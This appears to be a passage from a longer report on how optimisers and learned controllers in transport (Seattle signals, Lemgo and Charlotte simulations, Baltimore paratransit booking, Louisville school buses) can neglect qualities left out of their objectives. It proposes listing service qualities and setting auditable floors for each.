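Seattle's Mercer Street is a busy east-west road that runs through two dense neighbourhoods and leads to a freeway. The city rebuilt it between 2010 and 2015 and then installed SCOOT, an adaptive signal system that changes its timing as traffic changes. SCOOT adjusts the time a signal takes to go through all its phases (the cycle), each direction's share of that time (the split), and the delay between one junction's green light and the next (the offset). Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* that SCOOT calculates these adjustments with equations of traffic flow, so it is a mathematical optimiser, not a learned controller.

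Ostrow (2018), in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk*, argues that Seattle's adaptive traffic signals moved cars at the expense of people on foot. Ostrow reports that the signals sometimes skipped the walk phase even after somebody had pressed the button, and often showed "don't walk" while cars going the same way had a green light. Slow walkers did not get enough time to cross, although the city had lengthened the minimum crossing time at some junctions. Ostrow adds that the city's transport department did not measure pedestrian delay or count it when judging success.

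The rules for crossing times may explain why an optimiser that counts only vehicles would behave this way. The simulation by Poudel and colleagues follows American guidelines, which give pedestrians at least 7 seconds to set off and then enough time to cross at 3.5 feet per second. On a hypothetical crossing 84 feet wide, about seven lanes, that comes to 7 + 24 = 31 seconds. Two cars waiting on the side street might need only 10 seconds of green, so letting pedestrians cross alongside them would take another 21 seconds from the main road. An optimiser that counts only vehicles therefore scores better by giving the cars their 10 seconds and leaving the walk signal off. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second would need almost 34 seconds to cross, which is longer than even the full 31-second walk phase.

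Skipped walk phases quickly add to pedestrians' waits. If pedestrians arrive at random and may set off during *g* seconds of a *C*-second cycle, their average wait is (*C* − *g*)² ÷ 2*C*. With a 90-second cycle and 7 seconds to set off, that is 38 seconds. If the controller skips every other walk phase, pedestrians effectively face a 180-second cycle and their average wait rises to 83 seconds, an increase that the vehicle figures would not include.

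Ostrow's article is one critic's case against the signals and doesn't include a reply from the city. It has photographs and diagrams but no timed waits, so it can't show how much time pedestrians lost. It does show that they had noticed within about three years of the rebuilding, and that some were angry enough to put up protest stickers.

It also does not establish that the signals made travel worse overall. In a hypothetical example from Ostrow, each driver saves one minute along the whole street, while pedestrians lose two minutes each time they cross. With 1,000 drivers and 300 crossings, drivers would save 1,000 minutes and pedestrians would lose 600, a net gain of 400. With 600 crossings, pedestrians would lose 1,200 minutes, a net loss of 200. The vehicle data would be identical in both cases, so the city would need to count pedestrians and time their waits to tell which case applied.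 Even if there were a net gain, pedestrians might reasonably object to losing time.

Ostrow quotes design guidance from NACTO, an association of American city transport officials, which recommends using adaptive signals only in suburbs and near event venues, where traffic varies a lot. The guidance does not settle the dispute either, because Mercer Street is in the middle of the city but also serves a large event venue, Seattle Center. Ostrow answers that event crowds include many people on foot, so the signals favour cars most when the most people want to cross.

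### Simulations that count pedestrians

If the objective caused the trouble on Mercer Street, including pedestrians in that objective should help. Two research groups have trained controllers this way in simulation.

Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, modelled a congested junction in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. They counted the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that used it during one afternoon rush hour and reproduced that traffic in the model. Their learned controller was penalised for long queues and for the waiting times of the first vehicle in each lane and the first pedestrian at each crossing. After putting these quantities on similar scales, they weighted the pedestrian wait a quarter as heavily as the vehicle wait.

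Poudel and colleagues modelled a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one junction and seven crossings away from it. They estimated pedestrian numbers from Wi-Fi records and vehicle numbers from 21 minutes of video. One learned controller set all eight signals. Its reward function included a penalty that grew exponentially with the number of people or vehicles waiting multiplied by the longest wait among them.

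| Simulated street | Type of control | Average pedestrian wait (seconds) | Average vehicle wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemgo, rush hour | Fixed plan | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Lemgo, rush hour | Green for the longest queue | 8.2 | 63.1 |
| Lemgo, rush hour | Learned, with pedestrians in the objective | 2.0 | 37.9 |
| Charlotte, estimated demand | Fixed plan | 5.9 | 31.3 |
| Charlotte, estimated demand | No signals at the seven crossings | 2.1 | 20.7 |
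| Charlotte, estimated demand | Learned, with pedestrians in the objective | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Charlotte, double demand | Fixed plan | 6.0 | 42.6 |
| Charlotte, double demand | No signals at the seven crossings | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Charlotte, double demand | Learned, with pedestrians in the objective | 2.0 | 20.5 |

At double the estimated demand, the Charlotte controller cut waits by 67% for pedestrians and 52% for vehicles compared with fixed signal plans. But the seven real crossings have no signals, and drivers must give way. Compared with that layout, the controller saved no noticeable time at the estimated demand and mainly helped drivers at double demand. Its advantage over the real layout is safety, because without signals, conflicts between drivers and pedestrians over who should go first increased with demand, reaching about 28 per simulation at two and a half times the estimated level.

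Drivers and pedestrians could both gain because the fixed plan wasted so much time. At each crossing, it gave vehicles 40 seconds of green in every 62-second cycle, although only one vehicle entered the road about every 18 seconds. The learned controller used this wasted time by changing the signals more than five times as often. These gains resemble the first rows of the bus table, where the controller used up slack before it made driving less smooth. Ostrow describes Mercer Street as having more traffic than it can hold, so each extra second for pedestrians there is more likely to take a second from drivers. The Lemgo result is more encouraging, since that junction was congested and both groups still waited less.

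Neither comparison isolates the effect of including pedestrians in the controller's objective. To do that, researchers would have to train the same controller with and without them. In Lemgo, the rule that gave green to the longest queue did not account for pedestrians, but it was also a much cruder method. Müller and colleagues think the difference in objectives is probably the main reason for the large gap in pedestrian waits. That explanation is plausible but untested.

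In Lemgo, average vehicle speed was 9% higher under the fixed plan than under the learned controller, whose reward did not include speed. Few drivers would mind, since the learned controller cut their average wait by more than half. But the loss of speed shows that adding one missing quality to the reward still leaves others out.

A more serious omission is the time pedestrians need to finish crossing. In Charlotte, the fixed plan gave them 16 seconds to set off and cross 32 feet, while the learned controller could choose a new phase every 10 seconds. Poudel and colleagues describe a compulsory four-second yellow before every red signal, but no minimum crossing time. A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs about 13 seconds to cross, so anyone who set off a few seconds late could still be in the road when the signal changed. The reward counted time spent waiting, so it would not have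 reflected this danger.

The Lemgo design addresses the problem by constraining the learned controller, which can only request a phase. A separate unit, which traffic engineers programmed with the safety rules, grants or refuses each request. If pedestrians have not yet had their minimum green time, the unit keeps the current phase.

An average wait can also hide one very long one. In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to the Charlotte road and test how strongly the reward should penalize the worst individual wait. The basic penalty, which other researchers had proposed, is the longest wait multiplied by the length of the queue. Suppose five people wait 20 seconds each at one crossing, while at another, four people wait 5 seconds each and one waits 80. The average wait is 20 seconds at both crossings, but the penalty is 20 × 5 = 100 at the first and 80 × 5 = 400 at the second.

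They compared this product with two harsher versions, in which the penalty increased either linearly or, as in the 2025 study, exponentially. If the reward is scaled so that the two crossings score 1 and 4, an exponential penalty turns the scores into about 2.7 and 54.6, so the second crossing counts about 20 times as much as the first instead of four times. Compared with the basic product, the exponential version cut the longest wait by 31.8% for vehicles and 17.8% for pedestrians. Total waiting also fell, by 54.6% for vehicles and 15.1% for pedestrians, so protecting the worst-off person did not make everyone else wait longer. The linear version cut the longest pedestrian wait by only 1%. These reductions are averages over ten simulated runs. The study used the same road and had the same lead author as the 2025 study, so it is a follow-up and not an independent check.

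*DeCoR* also uses software to choose where the crossings go, but the layout objective doesn't protect the person with the longest walk in the way the signal timing protects the person with the longest wait. It rewards a short average time for pedestrians to reach a crossing and subtracts points for each crossing built. The resulting plan has four crossings instead of seven, and the average time to reach one falls by 23%. Someone who lived beside a removed crossing could have a longer walk even though the average improved.

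On real streets, a controller must detect people before it can count them. Müller and colleagues found that the existing sensors at the Lemgo junction could not supply all the information their controller needed, and that the town would have to add cameras or radar. A city that has sensors only for cars would need to add sensors as well as change the formula for the controller's objective.

### Baltimore's new booking system

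In November 2026, disabled riders in the Baltimore area started missing trips days after a change to their booking software. The evidence doesn't yet show that the software caused the problem.

The Maryland Transit Administration (MTA) runs Call-a-Ride, which subsidises on-demand trips for people with disabilities. A rider typically pays $3 and the state covers up to $40. The programme provided more than 1.4 million rides in the 2025 financial year. Riders used to book directly with transport companies, but since 9 November they have had to use a central phone line or an app, according to WCBM's *Maryland’s $274.5M taxpayer-funded ride program for disabled is broken, user says* (2026).

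Riders soon complained publicly. By 13 November, *Riders with disabilities say MTA's new paratransit system leaves them stranded* (Zawodny, 2026) had reported that people had been stuck at work and had missed medical appointments. CBS News' *Maryland blind and low-vision residents seek answers over MTA's Call-A-Ride disruptions* (2026) reported that members of the National Federation of the Blind of Maryland then took their concerns to MTA officials in person. Chris Danielsen, a blind officer of the federation, has collected reports of missed pickups, scheduling errors and trouble reaching dispatchers.

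Three explanations are possible, and they could all be partly right.

The most direct evidence concerns scheduling software, although it comes from one user. Danielsen told reporters from Spotlight on Maryland, whose story WCBM carried, that one ride to work never came, and that drivers called days later to say they were waiting for him. If so, the trip was in the system but reached the drivers at the wrong time. Danielsen also said that the app's round-trip option booked the return journey for immediately after the drop-off, whatever time the rider had requested. These look like booking errors rather than signs that the software was designed to improve some other figure at the expense of reliability. The story doesn't describe how the system assigns trips or what it is meant to optimize.

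The contracting process is another possible cause of the missed trips. Bid protests, faulty evaluations and a restart delayed the five-year, $274.5 million contract for years before the state approved it in August 2026. A change of contractor can't explain the missed trips, because the winner, MJ Management Services, had also run the programme under the previous contract. A rushed launch might explain them, and Danielsen says the system was not ready, but the contract records don't establish that the long delay caused a rushed launch.

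A shortage of drivers could produce many of the same symptoms. The Spotlight story mentions staffing shortages that delayed the review of bids, but it doesn't link them to drivers. The possibility is still worth checking because of what happened at the MTA's main paratransit service, which is separate from Call-a-Ride. In 2023, a federal investigation found that the main service had broken disability law through missed, very late and overlong trips. According to The Banner, the MTA replied that more funding, higher driver wages and an additional company had largely solved the problem.

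The cause of the Call-a-Ride failures is unknown. The MTA has acknowledged problems with the "app-based service" and called fixing them its top priority. Trip records could show whether booking or capacity was at fault. For each missed ride, an investigator would compare the time the rider requested, the time the system stored, the time it sent to a driver, and the time a vehicle arrived. The fault was in booking if the stored time was already wrong, and in capacity if the system sent the right time but no driver was free to accept the trip.

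The failures were also easy to notice because the booking system changed on a known date, so riders could compare the week before with the week after. Reporters were covering the failures within four days. If the same number of missed trips had built up gradually over two years, each rider would have had a few bad experiences and no obvious reason to connect them.

### What incident databases miss

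Researchers often start with collections of reported incidents when they want to know how frequently automation harms people. The transport entries in the AI Incident Database, which is public, show what these collections record well.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1367* (2026) describes a crash in Spokane, Washington, on 18 January 2026. The onboard navigation system of a double-decker bus reportedly directed its driver down a street with a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the upper deck, and seven of the ten people aboard went to hospital. The transit agency later told drivers not to use the system's maps for routing, and withdrew its double-deckers during an investigation. The driver was also cited for negligent driving, so the software may not be the only cause. The entry is based on one newspaper report.

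The error behind the crash could resemble those in less noticeable failures. A route planner without data on bridge heights can send a tall bus under a low bridge, just as one without data on kerbs can choose a stop where a ramp won't open. But the crash injured passengers and wrecked the bus, and a newspaper covered it within days. When a ramp won't open, the passenger may go home without anyone recording the problem.

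In an invented example, a delivery service uses software that plans routes to reduce the cost per parcel. Two neighbourhoods are slow to reach, so the software gradually leaves their parcels until later, and over a year their delivery time rises from two days to three. The increase averages about 28 minutes a week, which no customer would notice from one week to the next, so nobody could name a date on which the harm occurred. If the two neighbourhoods receive 5% of all parcels, the city-wide average rises by only 72 minutes, and slightly faster deliveries elsewhere would cancel that out.

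The AI Incident Database's rules make such cases harder to include. Each entry has an incident date, and an ordinary entry needs a report published somewhere else. The database also accepts "variants", which are similar events with the same causes, harms and AI system, without an outside report. This makes repeated harm easier to record, but only after somebody has publicised the first case.

The database can still include gradual harm. One entry concerns the navigation app Waze, which allegedly clogged streets and led drivers into unsafe manoeuvres. The entry is dated April 2015, though the congestion presumably built up over many days. It has three reports, compared with 22 for an entry about Waze directing drivers into wildfires and 25 for one about an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Three entries can't establish a general pattern, but they fit the expectation that sudden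 and dramatic harm attracts more coverage.

The low number of entries about lost boarding time or slower deliveries is therefore very weak evidence of how common those losses are, and it does not prove that they are widespread. Incident counts also lack a denominator. For example, the number of buses that hit bridges means little without the number of bus trips that software planned.

The wait-time fee shows how a hidden loss usually gets a date in the public record. Passengers had paid the fee on many separate trips, in amounts too small to make news individually. The recorded date, 10 November 2021, is the day the government filed its complaint.

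## Listing the qualities a service owes and setting a floor for each

Uber's wait-time rule had no category for passengers who needed longer to board, and according to Ostrow, Seattle did not measure the time pedestrians lost. Anyone comparing those designs with a list of what the service owed its users could have spotted both omissions before either system went into use. Such a list is most useful before an operator buys or retrains a controller, when it is still easy to change the objective, ask the supplier for another data feed or add a sensor.

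### Where the list comes from

Legal duties come first because the operator can't bargain over them. In the United States, *Paratransit as a Complement to Fixed Route Service*, in the eCFR, gives the federal rules for the paratransit that agencies must run alongside most ordinary bus routes. Some of these duties have exact limits. For example, an agency may not insist on moving a trip more than an hour from the time the rider requested, or charge more than twice the ordinary fare. Other legal duties have no number attached, such as the "adequate" boarding time on ordinary buses that draft guidance from the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) covers under its own heading. The wheelchair user in the bus example lost that time. An operator who lists this duty has to ask how much time is adequate.

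Technical standards are the second source. Complaints are the third, and they can reveal qualities that no lawyer or engineer thought of. One complaint is enough to add a quality to the list, though complaints are a poor guide to how widespread a problem is, as the Uber case showed.

The fourth source is interviews. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults, including 165 who had ridden in a driverless car, for the American Foundation for the Blind's *Navigating Toward AI*. These riders mentioned things a dispatch system could easily omit, such as an exact drop-off point, a sound that helps a blind passenger find the car, and a chance to recover lost property before the car leaves for its next customer.

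In the survey, only people who had ridden in a driverless car answered the questions about the ride. Only 9 of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities had done so, probably because many of them could not get into one. An operator who interviews current passengers will also miss people who gave up on the service or never managed to use it, and needs to look for them. *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) recommends involving disabled people who have no professional credentials, as well as disabled researchers and officials.

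Front-line staff know what the slack in a timetable protects. A bus timetable shows four spare minutes at the railway station, but the driver may know that those minutes let people from the last train catch the bus. Operators can find out by asking drivers and dispatchers what they would stop doing if each trip were given five minutes less.

### What the standards leave undefined

*Transportation* (2002), published by the European standards committee (CEN) and better known as EN 13816, is the European standard for quality in public transport. CEN confirmed it as current in February 2025 and recommends it to authorities preparing invitations to tender. The Slovenian edition, SIST (2003), has eight main categories: availability, accessibility, information, time, customer care, comfort, security and environmental impact. An operator who omits a category must explain why in writing.

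EN 13816 divides its eight categories into dozens of detailed criteria, and the operator can choose among these. "Starting/stopping", the closest match to smooth driving in the sixty-minute example, is two levels down, under comfort. An operator could include seats and cleanliness under comfort, leave out braking, and still comply. The standard is very useful for drawing up the list of qualities, but it doesn't set floors, because the operator chooses its own targets and decides what counts as unacceptable.

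The US paratransit rule forbids "substantial numbers of trips with excessive trip lengths", but defines neither "substantial" nor "excessive". FTA guidance explains "excessive" by comparison with ordinary public transport. An hour's ride for five miles is acceptable if the same journey by bus takes an hour, counting the walk, the wait and any transfers. FTA rejects a flat cap of 90 minutes because a journey that takes 25 minutes by bus could then take 85 by van. It also rejects a limit of twice the bus time, which would allow a one-hour bus journey to take two hours by van. Its model standard says "at least X percent" of paratransit trips should take no longer than the bus, but leaves X blank. According to FTA's review guide, federal reviewers ask each agency for its own definition of excessively long trips.

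The comparison with the bus is less reliable where software also runs the buses. If a controller adds ten minutes to the bus journey, a paratransit trip can take ten minutes longer and still pass. An agency can prevent this by using bus times from before the controller was installed as its own stricter reference.

ISO 2631-1, *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), explains how to measure the vibration that passengers feel. It contains no exposure limits, but an annex gives approximate comfort ranges, which *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. A ride is "not uncomfortable" below 0.315 m/s² and "extremely uncomfortable" above 2.0 m/s². The ranges in between overlap, so a reading of 0.9 m/s² is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable".

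For buses, a bigger difficulty is that these readings are averages over time (the root mean square, adjusted for the frequencies that people feel most). Suppose a 30-minute trip is smooth except for two seconds of braking at 3 m/s². The braking could throw a standing passenger off balance, but the average, ignoring the frequency adjustment, is 3 × √(2 ÷ 1,800) = 0.1 m/s², well inside the "not uncomfortable" range. ISO warns that such averages understate the effects of vibration with high peaks, and describes additional methods for cases where the peak is more than nine times the average, which includes this example, where it is 30 times.

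A limit on peak braking would suit a bus better. *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (2025) reports a threshold near 2 m/s² for cars, which is higher than for a bus or train because everyone in a car is seated. The floor for a bus should therefore be stricter than 2 m/s², but the operator must choose the exact number.

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, sets conditions for indoor comfort in Standard 55, *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023). The standard considers temperature, thermal radiation, humidity, air speed, activity and clothing together. A controller that reads only a thermostat has data on one of these six factors. The standard aims to satisfy "a majority" of occupants, while a fact sheet for the previous edition, ASHRAE's *Standard 55-2020*, put the share at 80%. A building could meet either target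 while the same few people were cold every day. The conditions are also meant for healthy adults, so a nursery or care home needs its own floor.

ASHRAE's *Ventilation and Acceptable Indoor Air Quality* (2025), or Standard 62.1, specifies minimum ventilation rates, which an operator can use as a floor for air supply. Meeting these rates doesn't guarantee good air in a particular room, so an operator who also wants that needs to choose something to measure there, such as carbon dioxide.

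### Turning a quality into a floor

An auditor can check a floor if it specifies the group it protects, the quantity measured, the level required, the time window and the share of cases that must meet the level. For example, "adequate boarding time" could become "each month, all wheelchair users board the first bus that arrives with a free wheelchair space." Here the group is wheelchair users, the quantity is the number of buses with a free space that arrive up to and including the one the user boards, the level is a maximum of one, the window is a month and the share is 100%.

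The group a floor applies to matters most, because a floor for all riders can permit the total exclusion of a small group. Suppose the floor requires that at least 99% of riders be able to board the first bus that arrives. If wheelchair users make up 1% of riders, the operator could leave all of them behind and still meet the floor.

Even "disabled riders" can be too broad a group. Heydarian and colleagues asked people who had ridden in driverless cars whether the experience was fully accessible. Among disabled riders, 65% said yes, compared with 75% of other riders, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 35 blind and low-vision riders, only 49% said yes, a statistically significant difference from sighted riders. But narrower groups contain fewer cases, and Moura warns that collecting data on people's disabilities can expose them to discrimination.

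The quantity should describe what happened to the passenger, which can differ from what happened to the vehicle. FTA's guidance includes an example. Many paratransit agencies tell drivers to wait at least five minutes for a rider. If the agreed pickup period starts at 11:00 and the van arrives at 10:55, the five minutes start at 11:00, so the driver should stay until 11:05. A dispatch system that started counting on arrival would release the van at 11:00 and might record the rider as a no-show. FTA counts this as a trip the agency missed. It also counts two denials when an agency refuses someone's outward journey and the person then no longer needs the return.

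Users' needs are a better starting point for setting the level than present performance, which may be wastefully high or already too low. For instance, a minimum crossing time should be based on how long slow walkers take to cross, regardless of how much time the signals give them now.

The window and the share depend on each other. If a route has ten wheelchair boardings a month, one failure lowers the success rate to 90%, so a monthly floor of 95% requires every boarding to succeed. A four-month window would allow two failures in 40 boardings, but the operator might not learn of a problem until the window ended.

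### Averages, the worst tenth and every case

The following table compares four kinds of floor over three invented months. In each month, a paratransit service runs 100 trips, and the operator compares each trip with the same journey by bus.

| Trips in the month | Average at most 5 minutes longer than the bus | At least 90% no longer than the bus | Worst tenth on average at most 15 minutes longer | Every trip at most 15 minutes longer |
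|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are 5 minutes longer | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 95 match the bus, 5 are 100 minutes longer | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 99 match the bus, 1 is 60 minutes longer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The average is the same in both months, although most people would much prefer the first. The second column has the form that FTA suggests, with X set at 90, and it gives the wrong result both times, failing a service that is slightly slow for everybody and passing one that strands five people for well over an hour and a half. Once a trip takes longer than the bus would, this floor gives a controller no reason to keep it from getting even longer, so an optimiser that needs to save vehicle time could load all the delay onto a few riders.

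A floor on the average of the worst tenth prevents this, because each extra minute for those riders raises the average. In the second month, five of the ten longest trips run 100 minutes over and the other five don't run over at all, so the average is 50. In the third month the average is only 6, so one bad trip doesn't break the floor. The same rider could still have that bad trip every month, which is a reason to check for repeats.

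A floor that applies to every case gives the strongest protection, but a single breakdown or snowstorm will breach it. The US paratransit rule excludes problems beyond the agency's control, such as traffic that nobody could have anticipated. FTA adds that regular rush-hour traffic does not qualify. Without such a narrow exception, staff will soon learn to ignore the alarm that a breach sets off.

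A floor that every case must meet therefore suits things the controller fully decides, such as whether to signal departure while somebody is still boarding. A floor on the worst tenth of cases suits trip lengths and waits, which depend partly on luck. A floor on the average is reasonable when the same people gain and lose, as is roughly true when a controller holds an early bus.

### Six qualities on one bus route

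The next table applies the procedure to the invented route where a controller tells drivers when to leave each stop. The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would need to set its own with riders and staff.

| Quality | Source | Can the controller affect it? | Does anyone measure it? | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual departures | EN 13816 | Yes | Yes | Each month, 80% of departures from each checkpoint are on time or up to 5 minutes late |
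| Boarding with a wheelchair | Law | Yes | No | Every wheelchair user boards the first bus with a free wheelchair space |
| Smooth driving | Complaints | Yes | No | On 95% of trips each month, braking stays below 1.5 m/s² except in emergencies |
| Connection from the last train | Drivers | Yes | No | Every night, the last bus waits up to 8 minutes if the train is late |
| Working ramps | Law | No | Yes | Every bus passes a ramp test before it leaves the depot |
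| Audible stop announcements | Law | No | No | Each quarter, 95% of the announcements in a sample are audible and early enough for riders to request the stop |

Wheelchair boarding, smooth driving and the train connection are exposed. Their rows have a "yes" followed by a "no", which means the controller can make each of them worse and no figure would show it.

"Can affect" has to include indirect effects. This controller does not control the brakes, but a driver who leaves late because of a hold may brake harder to make up the time. The train connection is at risk because the controller counts the wait as lateness. Only the drivers knew about the connection, so an operator who had relied on laws and standards would have had no row for it.

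"Measures" should also be read strictly, to mean that somebody regularly looks at a figure for the right group on the right route. The *Transit Accessibility Dashboard*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Inclusive Mobility Environments, ranks American cities and transit systems on accommodation, adjacency, availability and affordability. That is useful for comparing cities, but a citywide score can't show that the 8:15 bus leaves before people have boarded.

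The operator also owes riders audible announcements and should check them, but this controller gives no new reason to worry about them. The qualities in the exposed rows are more urgent. Ideally the operator starts measuring them before the controller runs, to have a baseline for comparison. Where that isn't possible, the operator can protect the time instead, for example by fixing the eight minutes at the station.

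The floors also have to be achievable together. Suppose wheelchair boardings occur on one trip in ten and make half of that trip's departures late. Punctuality then falls by 5 percentage points. A punctuality floor of 80% might allow for this, but a floor of 98% would put the first two rows in conflict, and drivers would have to decide at the kerb which floor to break. The operator should decide in advance which floor takes priority and write it down.

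### Keeping an incomplete list useful

No such list can be complete. The theorems on incomplete objectives suggest that the qualities it omits may be the ones that suffer, so a six-row table could mostly give the operator false confidence.

A list guarantees nothing, but this objection has less force when a controller has few permitted actions. For the bus route, the operator can consider how each action, such as holding a bus or signalling departure, affects the driver and the people on board, at the stop and further down the line. This will still miss things, but it is a much smaller task than describing everything people value.

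A general clause can also cover qualities that the list omits. The paratransit rule bans "any operational pattern or practice" that significantly limits the service, such as late pickups, denied or missed trips and excessively long trips. FTA has used this general wording to treat persistent late arrivals at appointments as a violation too, and to warn that long telephone waits could be one. The clause is too vague for software to enforce, but people can use it as grounds for adding a row when a new problem appears.

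The main reply to the objection is that the operator should reopen the list whenever the controller changes. The paratransit rule also offers a precedent here, because an agency that proposes to change its reservations system must consult the public again. Reviewing the list only on a fixed schedule could be too slow. According to STIB's *The service quality*, the Brussels operator's service-quality certificate lasts three years, with a yearly check of results. A controller could go through several versions in that time.

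Operators can recheck the existing floors after routine retraining, and reopen the list itself when they change the objective, the inputs, the permitted actions or the area served, or install a larger model. Reopening the list after every automatic update would be impractical; the learned controller in the Indiana house, for example, updated itself daily. Changes to permitted actions need particular care, because finer control over acceleration was enough to do harm in the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues.

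Suppose the next version of the bus controller can also send buses around congestion. The announcement system may then call out stops the bus skipped, so the last row of the table changes from "no" to "yes" and becomes exposed. The table also needs new rows for diversions, including one for how far riders must walk to a temporary stop and another for whether a ramp can open there.

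## Checking the assumptions given to the optimiser: Louisville's school buses in 2023

A bus plan that meets every minimum standard on paper can fail them all in practice if its timings are wrong. On 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year in Louisville, Kentucky, drivers struggled for hours with newly designed routes, and the last child got home at 10 pm. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reports that some parents spent hours trying to find their children. The district cancelled six days of classes, closing schools for more than a week.

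The school board later hired a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to investigate. Its report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, draws on 101 interviews, 109 survey responses from principals and visits to 32 schools. It also reproduces the spreadsheet in which the district and its software supplier recorded their planning assumptions, so readers can see how the numbers changed.

### A plan for fewer drivers

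The district, Jefferson County Public Schools, had been short of bus drivers for years. In June 2021 it hired AlphaRoute, a company that uses mathematical optimisation to set school start times and bus routes. The district finished the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August 2023. AlphaRoute's plan for about 65,000 students used 567 buses.

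The software optimised the routes only once. It did not learn from results or adjust the routes after buses started running, so any loss of service quality built into the plan affected students from the first morning instead of developing gradually.

GPS records from that morning show that 68% of recorded arrivals came after the school bell. The share was 45% at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40 and more than 80% at those starting at 9:40. Some records may be wrong because the district had not set up its GPS software properly, but Prismatic Services thinks it unlikely that all the late arrivals are errors.

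### How the numbers changed

AlphaRoute sent the district a list of questions, district staff filled in answers, and AlphaRoute then added its own notes. The table gives part of one set of answers. (Magnet schools are specialised schools that take students from across the district.)

| Question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
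| Extra time for each student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, extended because of the shortage | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet students |
| Students on a high-school bus | 66, but ideally not three to a seat | 55 |

The objective changed too. The district said it aimed to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute's note began with "reduce bus count" and went on to start times. Prismatic Services conclude that the note left out the district's concerns about crowding and long rides.

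That criticism is a little harsh on crowding, since AlphaRoute also lowered the maximum load on a high-school bus from 66 students to 55, which made crowding a limit instead of part of the objective. Ride length also became a limit, but a loose one, and cutting a 65-minute ride to 40 minutes doesn't improve the result when the objective is to use fewer buses. The district had also encouraged the emphasis on reducing the number of buses. In another set of answers, it allowed AlphaRoute to give students different morning and afternoon stops "as needed to reduce bus count".

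The audit attributes the lower timings to AlphaRoute but doesn't establish whether anybody at the district approved them. Staff knew about the 30 seconds by the time reporters asked, since the district told Clark and Hicks (*We tried to drive a JCPS bus route. Here’s how it went*) that the routes allowed 30 seconds per stop plus three seconds per student. The spreadsheet has five seconds per student, so even after the failure it was unclear which figure the final routes had used.

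The district's own figures were uncertain. Prismatic Services thinks the question marks probably mean that whoever filled in the form did not know what timings the district was using. The audit mentions no measurements behind either the 30-second or the 60-second figure, although someone could have collected some with a stopwatch over a few mornings.

### Ten minutes a run

The difference looks small until a bus has made all its stops. Suppose a morning run has 12 stops and picks up 50 students:

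- With AlphaRoute's figures, boarding takes 12 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 610 seconds, or about 10 minutes.
- With the district's figures, it takes 12 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,220 seconds, or about 20 minutes.

If the district's figures are right, a bus loses 10 minutes on every run, so one with no spare time between runs would finish its third run half an hour late. Drivers had been used to two runs each morning, but under the new schedule 358 of the 554 morning buses made three.

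The change in planned arrival times made this worse. A bus scheduled to arrive 15 minutes before the bell can fall 10 minutes behind and still be on time at its first school, as in the invented run.

| School | Delay so far | If the plan is to arrive 15 minutes early | If the plan is to arrive 5 minutes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 5 minutes before the bell | 5 minutes after the bell |
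| Second | 20 minutes | 5 minutes after | 15 minutes after |
| Third | 30 minutes | 15 minutes after | 25 minutes after |

Principals reported a similar pattern when Prismatic Services surveyed them four months into the school year. At schools starting between 7:40 and 8:10, 56% of principals said the last morning bus arrived by the bell. Only 3% said so at schools starting between 8:40 and 9:30, and none did at schools starting later. The share reporting a last bus more than 30 minutes late was 6% in the earliest group, 35% in the middle group and 39% in the latest.

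Prismatic Services visited schools in January and found late buses at all three main start times, but the problem did not clearly worsen through the morning. However, it watched only four schools at each start time and recorded whether any bus came after the bell, not how late the buses were. The survey is better evidence that delays accumulated.

It can't show that boarding time caused them, because any underestimate would build up from run to run in the same way. For their trial, Clark and Hicks picked a route at random and drove the morning half in a car, stopping for 33 seconds at each of about 46 stops. They reached the first school 20 minutes early but the last one 20 minutes after its bell, and finished 30 minutes behind schedule. Since they kept to the planned boarding time, the delay must have come from driving times, directions and their own wrong turns. By the district's figures,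 boarding one student at each stop would have added another 28 minutes.

In the afternoon they followed a driver who was practising her route and paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at most stops. She still finished more than 45 minutes late. This was one route on one day, but it suggests that correcting the boarding times alone would not have fixed the plan.

### What a punctual service would still have lost

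Everybody noticed the late buses. The plan also caused losses that punctuality figures would not have shown, because they would have occurred even if every bus had run on time.

Breakfast is the clearest example. Prismatic Services points out that a student who arrives five minutes before the bell can't collect and eat breakfast in the cafeteria, so students who depend on school meals would miss it unless schools let them eat in class. This would have happened even if every bus ran on time. The district's food service staff might have spotted the problem, but the planners did not meaningfully involve them.

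Walks to the bus also became longer. The district had been limiting them to a quarter of a mile for elementary students and half a mile for older ones, half the legal maximums. It told AlphaRoute that it was willing to accept longer walks. In January 2023 AlphaRoute reported a possible plan with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It gave the district no figures for how many students would be affected or by how much. Going from a quarter of a mile to half a mile adds about five minutes each way at an ordinary walking pace. Some routes also required children to cross a multilane road without a crosswalk, which a limit on walking distance would not prevent.

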